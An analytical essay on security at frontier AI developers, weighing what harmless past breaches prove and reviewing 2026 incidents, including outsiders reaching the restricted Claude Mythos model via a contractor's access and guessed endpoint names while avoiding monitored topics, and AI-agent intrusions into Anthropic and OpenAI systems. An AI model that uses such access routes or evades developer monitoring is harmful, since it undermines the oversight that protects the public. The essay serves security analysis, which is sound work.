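The incident data also comes mainly from attackers who used weaker models or had to get around a developer's safeguards. The NCSC published its review only two months after OpenAI released Astra, so most of the 337 incidents probably happened before that release. Nobody has reported an attack using a stolen copy of a model rated Critical, so the sceptics' best real-world evidence is of little use for predicting what such a theft would do.

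## How much four contained incidents can prove

No theft of a model like Astra is known, so anyone who cites experience to defend ordinary security has to rely on breaches from when the assets were much weaker. A short formula shows why we can learn so little about security from those breaches.

### Three factors behind the harm

The average harm that breaches at a company cause in a year is

*H* = *b* × *r* × *h*

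where *b* is the number of breaches per year, *r* is the chance that a breach reaches the asset, and *h* is the average harm if it does. Security mostly affects *b* and *r*. The last factor depends mainly on what the asset can do, who gets it and whether they want to use it, though a quick response can also lower it for some assets, such as chat logs.

Suppose a careful company has one breach every ten years, with a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the asset, while a careless company has five breaches a year, and half of them reach it. The careless company loses its asset 2,500 times as often. If each loss does $1,000 of harm, the careful company causes an average of $1 of harm a year and the careless one $2,500. Someone counting disasters would see no difference between them, because none of the losses is large enough to count. If each loss does $10 billion of harm, the averages are $10 million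 and $25 billion, and the difference is easy to see.

When *h* is close to zero, *H* is close to zero for any values of *b* and *r*, so we can't infer from a lack of severe harm how often intruders get in or how far they get. We have to examine the breaches themselves to learn that. In all four incidents, an asset reached people the company had not meant to give it to.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a belief on new evidence, makes this more exact. The rule multiplies the starting probability of each possibility by the chance of seeing the evidence if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to add up to one.

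The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Security is either adequate or inadequate, the assets are either harmless or dangerous, and each of the four combinations starts with a probability of 0.25. Harmless assets never lead to severe harm. If the assets are dangerous, the chance of avoiding severe harm after breaches like these four is 0.9 with adequate security and 0.125 with inadequate security. The 0.125 is above zero because a developer with inadequate security can still be lucky, for example if the thief lacks the means or the wish to do damage.

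| Security | Assets | Starting probability | Chance of no severe harm | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Harmless | 0.25 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Adequate | Dangerous | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| Inadequate | Harmless | 0.25 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Inadequate | Dangerous | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.04 |

The good outcome is some evidence of adequate security, raising belief in it from 0.50 to 0.63. But it raises belief that the assets were harmless slightly more, to 0.66. The outcome makes it unlikely that the assets were dangerous and the security bad, but it does little to distinguish between the other three combinations.

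If tests show that the assets were harmless, only the two harmless rows remain. They are equally likely, so belief in adequate security falls back to 0.50. Statisticians call this explaining away. Once one cause fully accounts for a result, the result no longer supports the other cause. If tests instead show that the assets were dangerous, belief in adequate security rises to 0.88.

The example so far leaves out the evidence from the breaches themselves. Suppose the chance of seeing breaches like these is 0.2 if security is adequate and 0.8 if it is not. Belief in adequate security then falls to 0.30, even with the good outcome included. If the assets were harmless, it falls to 0.20, the same as it would from the breaches alone.

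Other assumptions give other answers:

| Assumption | Belief after the good outcome | After counting the breaches too | If the assets were also harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Assets start with a 90% chance of being dangerous | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Assets start with a 10% chance of being dangerous | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dangerous assets with inadequate security avoid severe harm 70% of the time | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
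| Adequate security still has a 0.6 chance of such breaches | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Adequate security starts at 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The most important disagreement is probably about how surprising the breaches were. A defender of ordinary security can reasonably say that a whole industry will have a few breaches in two years even if most companies are careful. If the other original numbers stay the same, the final probability that security is adequate is above 0.50 when such breaches have more than a 0.47 chance of happening under adequate security. A chance that high seems plausible for one skilled intrusion, but less so for a database with no password.

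The example also treats "adequate security" as a single fact about four companies, but Meta's decision to send out weights is not evidence about DeepSeek's servers. A separate calculation for each company would be more realistic, but each would rest on a single incident. In each calculation, if the assets were harmless, the good outcome would still not be evidence that security was adequate.

### What four cases can rule out

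Without the security explanation, the record of four cases is very little evidence that breaches at AI developers don't end in disaster.

If the cases are independent and each has the same chance *p* of leading to severe harm, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^4. By the usual 95% standard, the record rules out a value of *p* only if that value would make four harmless outcomes less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives is

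*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53.

So the record does not rule out that about half of such breaches end in severe harm. The true rate is probably much lower, but the evidence for that comes from other sources, such as tests of what the models could do.

| Comparable cases, none with severe harm | Highest rate the record allows |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

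At two known incidents a year, it would take about 150 years to collect the 299 cases needed to put the chance of mass casualties per breach below 1%. Most people would not accept even a 1% chance, and a bound below 0.1% would require 2,995 cases.

The 53% figure is also too low, because the four cases are not comparable. Two were leaks of weights, one was a break-in to a messaging system and one was an open database. The two leaks, LLaMA and miqu, are the closest match, but two cases allow a rate of up to 78%. They are also not fully independent, because Mistral made miqu from LLaMA's successor.

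All four incidents also happened while the available models were weak, which could explain all four good outcomes. None involved a leak of a *dangerous* model, so they can't rule out any rate of severe harm from such leaks, even 100%.

The four incidents are also not a random sample. The public learned of them because leakers posted files openly, insiders spoke to a newspaper, and Wiz published its findings. A thief who wanted to profit from an asset or use it in an attack would have good reason to keep quiet. The known cases may therefore overrepresent people who meant no harm.

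### What engineers infer from a record without failures

Engineers who build aircraft controls and railway signals have a similar problem, because they need to know, before they have watched a system for long, that it will almost never fail. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much a record without failures can show. One of their examples was the requirement that critical systems on airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

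They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown average rate. If an observer starts with no idea of that rate and sees no failure for a time *t*₀, the chance of getting through a further time *t* without one is

*R* = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion more hours, the observer would need to have already watched it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

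From the LLaMA leak in March 2023 to the end of 2025, 34 months passed with no report of severe harm from a breach at an AI developer. For an observer who knew nothing else, the formula gives a 74% chance that the next 12 months would also pass without severe harm, and a 22% chance for the next ten years. These are poor forecasts because people know other things, including how weak the models of 2023 were. But they show how little evidence the quiet period provides by itself. The formula also assumes a constant rate of severe harm, which may rise as models become more dangerous.

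An observer with good reasons for confidence can start from a stronger belief. Littlewood and Strigini's general formula is

*R* = ((*β* + *t*₀) / (*β* + *t*₀ + *t*))^*α*

where *α* and *β* describe what the observer believed beforehand. If *α* is 1, *β* works like extra hours without failure that the observer credits to the system in advance. To get an even chance of a million more hours from 1,000 hours of testing, *β* has to be 999,000, so 99.9% of the confidence comes from the observer's earlier belief and 0.1% from the test. A security team can likewise be very confident after a few quiet years only if it already had strong grounds for confidence.

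If a method has worked *n* times out of *n*, and we again start from ignorance, the expected chance that it works next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After four successes this is 5/6, which leaves a 1 in 6 chance of failure. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this was probably optimistic, because it treats the next case as similar to the earlier ones. They asked whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building electronic flight controls, and found that no convincing measure of similarity existed. Protecting Astra may look much like protecting GPT-4 to a company's security team, which uses many of the same tools for both, but not to an intelligence service deciding which is worth stealing.

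Even a very good record can end suddenly. Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

Repairing the flaws that a breach reveals, as OpenAI and DeepSeek did, usually improves security, but the gains get smaller over time. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose makers fixed a fault after every failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time the system could then be expected to run before failing again. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the average expected at that point. The faults that cause the most trouble tend to show up first, and the rest take longer to find. A repair can also create a new fault.

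Security is harder in one respect, because attackers look for rare software faults on purpose, while ordinary users run into them by accident. A flaw that would go unnoticed for years in normal use may be the first thing a skilled intruder tries.

One solution is to rely less on any single system. Under British guidelines for nuclear power, designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed, so they had to add separate safety mechanisms. RAND's higher security levels similarly include independent layers of defence. If two layers each fail once in 100 attacks, and do so independently, an attacker gets past both once in 10,000 attacks. But if one in ten of the first layer's failures has a cause that also defeats the second, such as an employee with access to both, the attacker succeeds about once in 900. Littlewood and Strigini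 cite experiments in which backup programs written by separate teams also failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

### How people read a lucky outcome

People can correct for a small sample, but psychologists have found that a good outcome can also change how dangerous a threat feels. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argued that organisations learn from obvious failures but have more trouble learning from near misses, where chance helped prevent a failure. People tend to count near misses as successes and feel safer.

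Dillon and Tinsley's experiments used decisions about space missions. In the second, all participants received data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. The paragraph made that group more willing to take risks. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that people who learned of earlier near misses were also less likely to buy flood insurance. The effect appeared among professional risk experts as well as the general public.

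The details of a near miss can reverse its effect on later decisions. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), some participants facing a hurricane heard about an earlier near miss that did no damage, some about one with obvious bad consequences, and some about none. Those who heard about the harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than either of the other groups. They had become more optimistic, but their general appetite for risk had not changed.

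In *Close encounters*, a summary of this research, Dillon calls a near miss "resilient" if people take it as a sign that the system can cope, and "vulnerable" if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. The same event can be seen either way. After the LLaMA leak, someone could conclude that the world can cope with leaked weights, or that a company can lose control of a model within a week. RAND's 2024 study took the second view.

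There is also evidence against a general tendency to relax after a near miss. The studies of space missions and hurricanes asked people what they would do in imaginary situations, but *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) used real money. Its 160 participants watched a roulette wheel with 18 fields, one of which cost them 18 units of experimental money unless they had insurance. In a near loss, the wheel stopped next to the losing field. Near losses made no significant difference when participants valued the insurance individually. When they traded it with each other, buyers became slightly more cautious after a near loss, raising their offers by about 0.26 units from a typical offer of around two.

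Participants in that experiment knew the odds, so they learned nothing new from a near loss and were right not to change their valuations. AI developers do not know their odds, so they can more easily be optimistic about them. *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas* (Rosoff, Cui and John, 2013) is a closer comparison. In its first experiment, recalling a near miss made people choose safer responses when the choices were described in terms of gains. Together the experiments suggest that a lucky escape can make people either careless or careful, depending partly on how it is described.

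BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that Peter Madsen and colleagues found NASA recognised near misses more often when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of a project. Madsen said leaders have to back up what they say about safety, because employees are good at noticing what managers really value.

*Failing to Learn from Experience about Catastrophes* (Meyer, 2012) cautions that spending less on protection after some quiet years isn't always a mistake, because the danger may have been smaller than people first thought. But it is a mistake to treat an outcome as evidence of safety when it would have been the same with or without good protection.

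These researchers' definition of a near miss requires a real chance of disaster. The LLaMA leak was probably not a near miss for severe harm, because the model was too weak to cause it. The luck was mostly in the timing, since the same arrangement for sharing weights could have failed with a much stronger model. The DeepSeek exposure was closer to a near miss, but it risked users' privacy rather than mass casualties.

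### Whether anything could refute the case for stronger security

Someone who favours stronger security can describe any harmless breach as a warning, saying it did no damage because the leaked asset was weak, and can blame a damaging breach on weak security. No outcome would count against their view, and the demand for more protection would keep growing.

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) makes this complaint precise. A successful attack proves that a system was insecure, but no observation can prove that a system is secure, because a later attack could still succeed. So nobody can disprove the claim that a particular measure is necessary, since that would require showing that a system without it is secure. Companies therefore have reason to add measures after new attacks, but never gain a reason from experience to drop one.

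Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for 15 years without incident. This does not refute the claim that someone will guess such a password, because the claim sets no deadline. Advice based on such claims can accumulate until nobody can follow it. A person who used a different random password of moderate strength for each of 100 accounts would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, which is about equivalent to memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi.

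The complaint applies to AI security too. If a company lacked one of RAND's SL3 controls, no number of years without an incident would prove that control unnecessary. But a single disaster could refute the claim that ordinary security is enough. That claim is therefore easier to refute than the claim that a control is necessary, which is usually a virtue in a theory. But the disaster that refuted it could cause mass casualties, so it makes sense to look for safer tests.

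The weak-asset explanation of the four incidents has already faced some tests. The experiments with GPT-4 could have found that it greatly helped people plan biological attacks, and the survey of criminal chatbots could have found that most of them were built on LLaMA. Either result would have made it much harder to say that LLaMA was harmless.

Claims about the future need conditions and a deadline. Herley suggests naming the circumstances in which a security measure should make a visible difference, so that its supporters have to give up the claim if it makes none. A useful measure can make no visible difference for a long time. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks. Attackers may also ignore a weakness because they have an easier way in, or attack so rarely that a real difference would not show up for years.

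Each side can commit itself to tests of this kind:

| Claim | Circumstances | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The developers' protections kept harm low | Capable criminals, or testers with similar resources, seriously try to reach weights at several companies with ordinary security | They usually succeed |
| The developers' responses kept harm low | A dangerous file starts to spread outside a company | The company rarely stops it before others have full copies |
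| The assets of 2023 to 2025 were too weak for severe harm | Researchers compare people with and without those models on dangerous tasks | The models give people a large advantage |
| Stronger models would do severe harm in the wrong hands | Models with similar abilities are freely available without safeguards for a year or more | Attacks do no more damage than earlier trends would predict |
| Dangerous models need more than ordinary security | Expert teams with a state's resources spend months attacking companies that have only ordinary security | They almost never reach the weights |

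The most useful tests measure *b* and *r* directly, without anyone suffering *h*. If 59 serious and comparable attempts all failed to reach a company's weights, the same calculation that gives an upper limit of 53% for four cases would put the chance of success per attempt below 5%. That would be much better evidence for ordinary security than another harmless leak.

The fourth test does not need a theft either. Peter Haigh of the NCSC expected open-weight models to match Astra's hacking abilities during 2027. If they do, and attacks a year or two later are no more damaging than before, developers probably exaggerated the danger and the case for expensive protection becomes weaker. But defenders will have had time to repair many flaws by then, so the result would be weaker evidence of what a thief could have done with the same abilities months earlier.

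People who predict severe harm should also say how likely they think it is after each theft of a dangerous model. If they say 50%, the chance of no severe harm after five thefts would be only 3%. If they say 10%, that chance would fall below 5% only after 29 thefts. The lower estimate is much harder to refute from experience, but it could still justify strong protection if the harm would be large enough.

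These tests answer only part of Herley's complaint. If expert teams regularly beat ordinary security, companies need something better, but that would not prove they need all eight of SL5's layers, since five might be enough. RAND can test whether a set of measures is sufficient by having people attack it. To find out which measures are unnecessary, someone would have to remove them one at a time and repeat the attacks, which would be unwise on a system that holds a dangerous model.

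## The incidents of 2026, when developers held dangerous models

During 2026, outsiders ran rough versions of some of these tests on Anthropic and OpenAI, sometimes with permission and sometimes without. Both developers came to hold models that they thought could do serious damage in the wrong hands, so it became harder to explain a good outcome by saying the models were too weak to do much harm.

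### How a chat group came to use Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too useful to attackers for general release, and gave about 40 companies access to it. A handful of unauthorized users got access the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on documents and one anonymous person familiar with the matter.

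The users belonged to a private Discord chat channel whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. They use bots and other tools to search for details that companies have left on unsecured websites. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which quotes Bloomberg's report at length, describes how they got in. One person had permission to use some of Anthropic's models through contract work evaluating them for another company. The group used this access and guessed where Anthropic hosted Mythos from the format it had used for earlier models.

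As with LLaMA and miqu, the access began with someone the developer had reason to trust. Meta had sent its weights to the people who could leak them, but the contractor's permission apparently did not cover Mythos, and the group got around a barrier that Anthropic had in place.

Bloomberg's source said that the members wanted to play with new models, not wreak havoc. According to the source, they asked Mythos to do things like build simple websites and avoided questions about cybersecurity so that Anthropic would be less likely to notice them. The source seems to have been the contractor, who had good reason to make the group look harmless. No one has published an independent account of what the members asked the model.

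Anthropic confirmed on 22 April that it was investigating. It told CBS News that it had so far detected no breach outside a vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). It does not appear to have published final findings. The interim statement is compatible with the group's story, because using a model through a vendor's access does not require breaking into Anthropic's network.

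Anthropic may not have known about the group until journalists asked. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access", which sounds more like a response to the news than to its own monitoring. By then the group had been using the model for two weeks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that Bloomberg found the group still had access when the story was published.

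The source also claimed that the group could access many other unreleased Anthropic models. If so, the weakness probably lay in how Anthropic controlled vendors' access in general rather than in one mistake during a busy launch.

### Using a model without having its weights

The group could use Mythos but did not obtain its weights. The group's members sent requests to a copy running on somebody else's servers, so Anthropic could keep its safeguards in place and end their access by closing the accounts.

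A developer that can cut off access can shorten the time in which misuse does extra damage. At the earlier example's rate of $10 million a month, two weeks of misuse would do about $5 million in extra damage, compared with $55 million for stolen weights.

But closing an account does not take back what the model has already produced. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it had used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws. Someone with the same access and worse intentions could have collected flaws for two weeks and kept using them until the software's makers found them too.

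It is less certain how much the group could have added to what criminals can already do. Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing", though he is chief executive of its main competitor, OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* notes that older models can find many of the same flaws, but more slowly.

David Lindner, head of information security at the company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak of this kind "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the 40 partner companies probably had access. LLaMA's long list of approved researchers created the same risk. But the reported route to Mythos went through a contractor who evaluated models, not through a partner company, so even more people could get close to Mythos than the partner list suggested.

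### What the Mercor breach contributed

The group knew how Anthropic labelled its models partly because of an earlier theft from Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help developers train AI. Tom's Hardware traces that theft to LiteLLM, an open-source tool that a hacking group called TeamPCP had compromised. Another group, Lapsus$, used the compromise to get into Mercor.

The thieves allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data, including personal information about the people Mercor had recruited. Several class actions followed, and Meta paused its contracts with Mercor. The loss of a naming format would have looked trivial to Anthropic. It is hard to see what anyone could do with the format alone, since it is not weights, an algorithmic insight, user data or an access key.

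The format became useful only when someone who already had a contractor's access combined it with that access. Knowing the format may only have saved the group some time, since the group's bots were collecting similar details anyway. Still, the Mercor breach shows why it can be too early to call an incident harmless. The posts on OpenAI's forum in 2023, or the folder structure in DeepSeek's logs, could also have helped someone with a later attack, and the victims would have had little reason to connect that attack to the earlier incident.

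### Anthropic's accidental exposures in March

Outsiders knew about Mythos before Anthropic announced it, because in March a misconfigured content management system for the company's website made details of the model public. MediaPost's *Anthropic's Legal Wins, IPO, Next-Gen 'Mythos' Leap* reports that Anthropic blamed "human error" and acknowledged that the model was a "step change". The Discord group may well have learned what to look for from the exposure.

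Later the same month, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic accidentally published source code for Claude Code, its programming tool.

Nobody had to get past a barrier in either case, much as at DeepSeek. But the files were of limited use to an attacker. Claude Code is the program through which customers use the model, so its source code does not contain the model or explain how Anthropic trained it. The people who run a website or package a program for release may also have no role in guarding the model's weights. The two exposures are fair evidence about how careful Anthropic is day to day, but weak evidence about its strongest protections.

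### Cathedral's route into Anthropic's business systems

In October a more determined group targeted Anthropic, this time by invitation. Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI tools for cybersecurity, took part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding and reporting flaws in the company's systems. Former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, had founded Cathedral only months earlier.

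The Washington Post reported on 26 October that Cathedral had got into Anthropic's internal data and messaging systems. According to Inc. Russia's detailed summary of the Post's account, Cathedral's AI agents needed less than 12 hours to find a way in. They exploited flaws in software that Anthropic and many other companies use for sales and administration.

According to Anthropic, the researchers had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success, so the 12 hours cover only the part of the attempt that worked. Those failed days are some of the better evidence for Anthropic's security, although the account of them comes from the company itself. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* gives a slightly different account, in which people failed for a few days before AI agents succeeded. In that version, switching to AI agents may have mattered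 as much as switching targets.

Once inside, Cathedral could read meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, in which employees discussed the company's advanced models. The systems also held contact details for some customers and partners and basic account records. Anthropic said the researchers did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or the model weights.

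This is similar to what was taken from OpenAI's forum in 2023. Neither side has said how much technical detail about the models Cathedral could see.

Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had shut off access "the same day". It is unclear whether that meant the day of the first warning or the day of the report. If several days passed between the two, the monitoring helped much less than the statement suggests. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) points out that detecting an intruder is not the same as stopping one, since Cathedral still had time to read salaries and transcripts.

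The company also told federal officials, found no sign that anyone else had used the same route, and switched off the affected programs until their makers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. Darin Fredde of the security company Ridge Security gave Anthropic credit for this in comments to TechRadar, but said someone independent should verify that the route is closed.

### The dispute over severity and the programme's rules

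Cathedral's draft report called the break-in a "wake-up call for every company in America", because weaknesses in ordinary software could expose even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated what the findings meant for national security. It also accused the researchers of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything they had done inside Anthropic's systems.

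Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good practice in security research, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). That does not quite answer the claim against it, because a researcher can read very little data and still fail to report some of it.

The accusation matters because a bounty programme depends on full reports. In its published rules, Anthropic asks for detailed reports with reproducible steps, which a company needs to find and close every gap. If a report is incomplete, the company must work out the rest from its own logs, which may not cover all of the activity. Outsiders cannot verify the accusation because they have neither the logs nor the full report.

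Both sides had money at stake. Investors valued Cathedral at $1.4 billion, and Infobae suggests that a frightening report was Cathedral's best advertisement. Anthropic had filed for its stock market listing hours before the story appeared, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's report *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi*. An anonymous senior official in the Trump administration sided with Cathedral, saying that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. But the official was not neutral either, because three federal agencies had recently signed contracts with Cathedral.

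Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition and a former director of Stanford's Internet Observatory, gave the closest thing to an independent opinion. He reviewed the findings at the Post's request and concluded that Cathedral had found a serious problem. He called connections to outside software a hard problem for every company, but he thought the findings showed a gap in how Anthropic managed its suppliers and said it could have done better.

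Other security specialists saw poor basic hygiene around third-party software rather than a sophisticated AI attack, TRT Haber reports. If they are right, Cathedral's result is less evidence of the power of AI agents than of weak ordinary security at Anthropic, which on this point fell short of what a well-run technology company should manage. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs disagreed slightly, telling TechRadar that a company is no safer than its weakest supplier, however good its in-house engineering.

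### Hacktron's entry into OpenAI's code

OpenAI had a similar intrusion in July. Three researchers from Hacktron AI, a security start-up, found a flaw in Discourse, the outside service that hosts OpenAI's public discussion forum. They combined it with a second flaw, in how OpenAI handled logins, to take over some employees' ChatGPT accounts. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, reports that one of these accounts let them read files in a private code repository called Monorepo.

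People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the newspaper that Monorepo holds many of the company's algorithmic secrets, though probably not its model weights. The researchers said they stopped when they realised they could see sensitive data. Before stopping, they suggested a small change to a documentation file to prove they had been there. OpenAI did not accept the change, and its review found "limited reads" of information about private repositories and of code changes.

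Hacktron's researchers used a version of Claude with fewer restrictions, which Anthropic offers to vetted security professionals. On 23 July that version could not turn the forum's flaw into a working attack. Anthropic released a stronger model that evening, and by the next day it had produced one. The flaw had become much more dangerous overnight, even though OpenAI's defences had not become worse.

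The attempt took Hacktron's three people less than three days, or less than nine days of work in total, and cost under $3,000 in AI use. Level 2 on Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' scale should usually stop a lone attacker with several weeks and $10,000. So either OpenAI's protection for its insights was below level 2 at this point, or AI tools have made an attacker with that budget stronger than the scale assumes. The researchers had the advantage of a special version of Claude that a criminal would not be entitled to use, but the security company ThreatDown found people selling illicit access to such accounts for as little as $800.

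OpenAI fixed its part within 14 hours of the report and paid $6,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026) explains that the reward covered only the login flaw because the forum was outside the bounty programme. A researcher who strictly followed the programme's limits might never have examined the forum, where the attack began, but a thief would have ignored those limits. After costs, the payment left the three researchers with about $3,500, very little compared with what a competitor might pay for the repository's contents.

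OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company afterwards took a quarter of its production engineers off their projects to work on defence, and that they found and fixed several serious problems. OpenAI had another reason to check its security. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all entered outside organisations' systems during tests in 2026, as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* and Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) report.

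### The recording device in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September OpenAI found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* describes the criminal complaint, which alleges that he had been near the room about half a dozen times in September without permission to use it. OpenAI added a camera, which allegedly filmed him checking behind the television.

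Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to the single charge, intercepting spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. No court has ruled on the allegations. The complaint does not explain what he might have wanted any recordings for. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

Whether anyone else was involved is in dispute. Prosecutors said that the Saudi government had paid for one-way tickets for Alfozan's wife and child, and that a member of the Saudi military later rebooked them. The defence replied that this person was a relative and that the wife had left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). The FBI's director, Kash Patel, called protecting American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities, in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Saudi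 OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly planting $14 recording device*.

On 24 November a judge allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes the defence motion, in which his lawyers said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors objected that the defence wrongly assumed their investigation was over.

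Whoever planted it, the device shows a limit of protecting files, because a person who can record executives discussing a new training method does not need access to Monorepo. The board reportedly cost $14. OpenAI's security staff did well to find the device about two days after someone installed it, but it had a wireless connection, so someone might have been able to retrieve recordings without returning for it. OpenAI has not said whether the device recorded anything.

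### How the results fit the two explanations

None of these incidents is known to have led to severe harm. The reasons seem to differ a great deal:

| Incident | Most valuable thing reached | What probably kept the harm down |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Use of a restricted model | The users' choices, partly because they feared detection |
| March exposures | Source code of a product, details of an unreleased model | The limited value of the files |
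| Cathedral | Internal messages about advanced models | Separate systems for code and weights, and an intruder who reported the flaws |
| Hacktron | A repository of algorithmic secrets | The researchers' decision to stop |
| Recording device | Unknown, possibly conversations | OpenAI's discovery of the device, if it had recorded little |

The Discord group reached Mythos on the first day and kept using it for two weeks. Under the security explanation, we would expect a developer to keep outsiders from reaching a restricted model, or to cut them off quickly. Anthropic's monitoring helped somewhat, because the members avoided cybersecurity questions partly for fear of it. But a criminal who needed only a few days of access and expected to lose it anyway would have had less reason to be careful.

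The weak-asset explanation does not explain the outcome well either. Mythos could find serious flaws in widely used software, but the group apparently never asked it to. Anthropic judged the risk of a catastrophe from the model to be low, so it would be an exaggeration to say the group came close to causing one. Still, the Mythos case is closer to a near miss than any of the four earlier incidents, because the outcome depended on what a few hobbyists chose to do.

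Cathedral's attempt is the best evidence for the security explanation. The researchers got into several business systems but could not reach the weights or AI code. Infobae goes further and argues that each laboratory is in effect two companies, one that guards its models closely and another that pays salaries and sells licences with the same tools as an ordinary manufacturer. In its view, the intruders at Anthropic and OpenAI all failed to get into the part that guards the models.

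This is probably too generous. Hacktron's researchers read files in a repository of algorithmic secrets, which belongs in any sensible vault, and they say they chose to stop. Cathedral may not have tried very hard to reach the weights either. It had a strong commercial reason to try, since copying or even touching them would have made its report far more dramatic, but good practice in security research is to stop well short of that.

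We can adapt the calculation for OpenAI's forum to show how much this matters. Suppose a strong barrier always holds, a weak one fails half the time when someone tests it, and we initially consider the two equally likely. If there was a 20% chance that Cathedral tested the barrier, the safe outcome raises belief in a strong barrier from 50% to about 53%. A 60% chance raises it to 59%, and certainty raises it to 67%. Cathedral's result is therefore only moderate evidence that the separation of systems works, and only against this kind of attacker.

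Separation also protected insights less well than weights. Cathedral could read Slack messages about advanced models, and Hacktron could read OpenAI's code. Both developers seem to have put their strongest protections around the weights, but a competitor that wants to catch up may care more about the messages and the code.

### What a patient state intruder would do differently

Lindner concluded from the Mythos case that if a random Discord group had got access, "it's already been breached by China". The anonymous official drew a similar lesson from Cathedral. Their reasoning is sound for the systems these outsiders entered, because an intelligence service should be able to do whatever hobbyists and a young start-up can. But it does not show that a foreign government has entered those systems, and it does not extend to the weights, which neither group is known to have reached.

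An intelligence service would also have more time. Cathedral's agents needed less than 12 hours to find a way in, while a year-long operation would have more than 700 times as long. Once inside, an intelligence service would have no programme rules to follow and no reason to report what it found. Meeting transcripts, salaries and job offers would not only prove it had got in but could also help it learn who works on the most valuable projects and whom to approach.

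To steal a leading model, a state would also have to get past measures such as Anthropic's limit on how fast data can leave its network. Nobody in these incidents is known to have tried to copy weights in bulk, so the incidents did not test that limit. They also did not test the rule that two people must authorise access to the weights, which a state might try to defeat by recruiting or deceiving employees over several months.

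If the suspicion about Saudi Arabia is correct, the recording case comes closest to testing a developer's security against a trained agent. Prosecutors have not charged anyone with spying for a government.

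## Breaches the public record would miss, and tests that do not rely on it

None of the four developers was the first to announce its own incident. The people who leaked LLaMA and miqu posted the files online. Two people familiar with the intrusion at OpenAI told the New York Times about it more than a year after the company had told its staff. Wiz published its discovery of DeepSeek's open database. In 2026 the press revealed the Discord group's use of Mythos and Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic.

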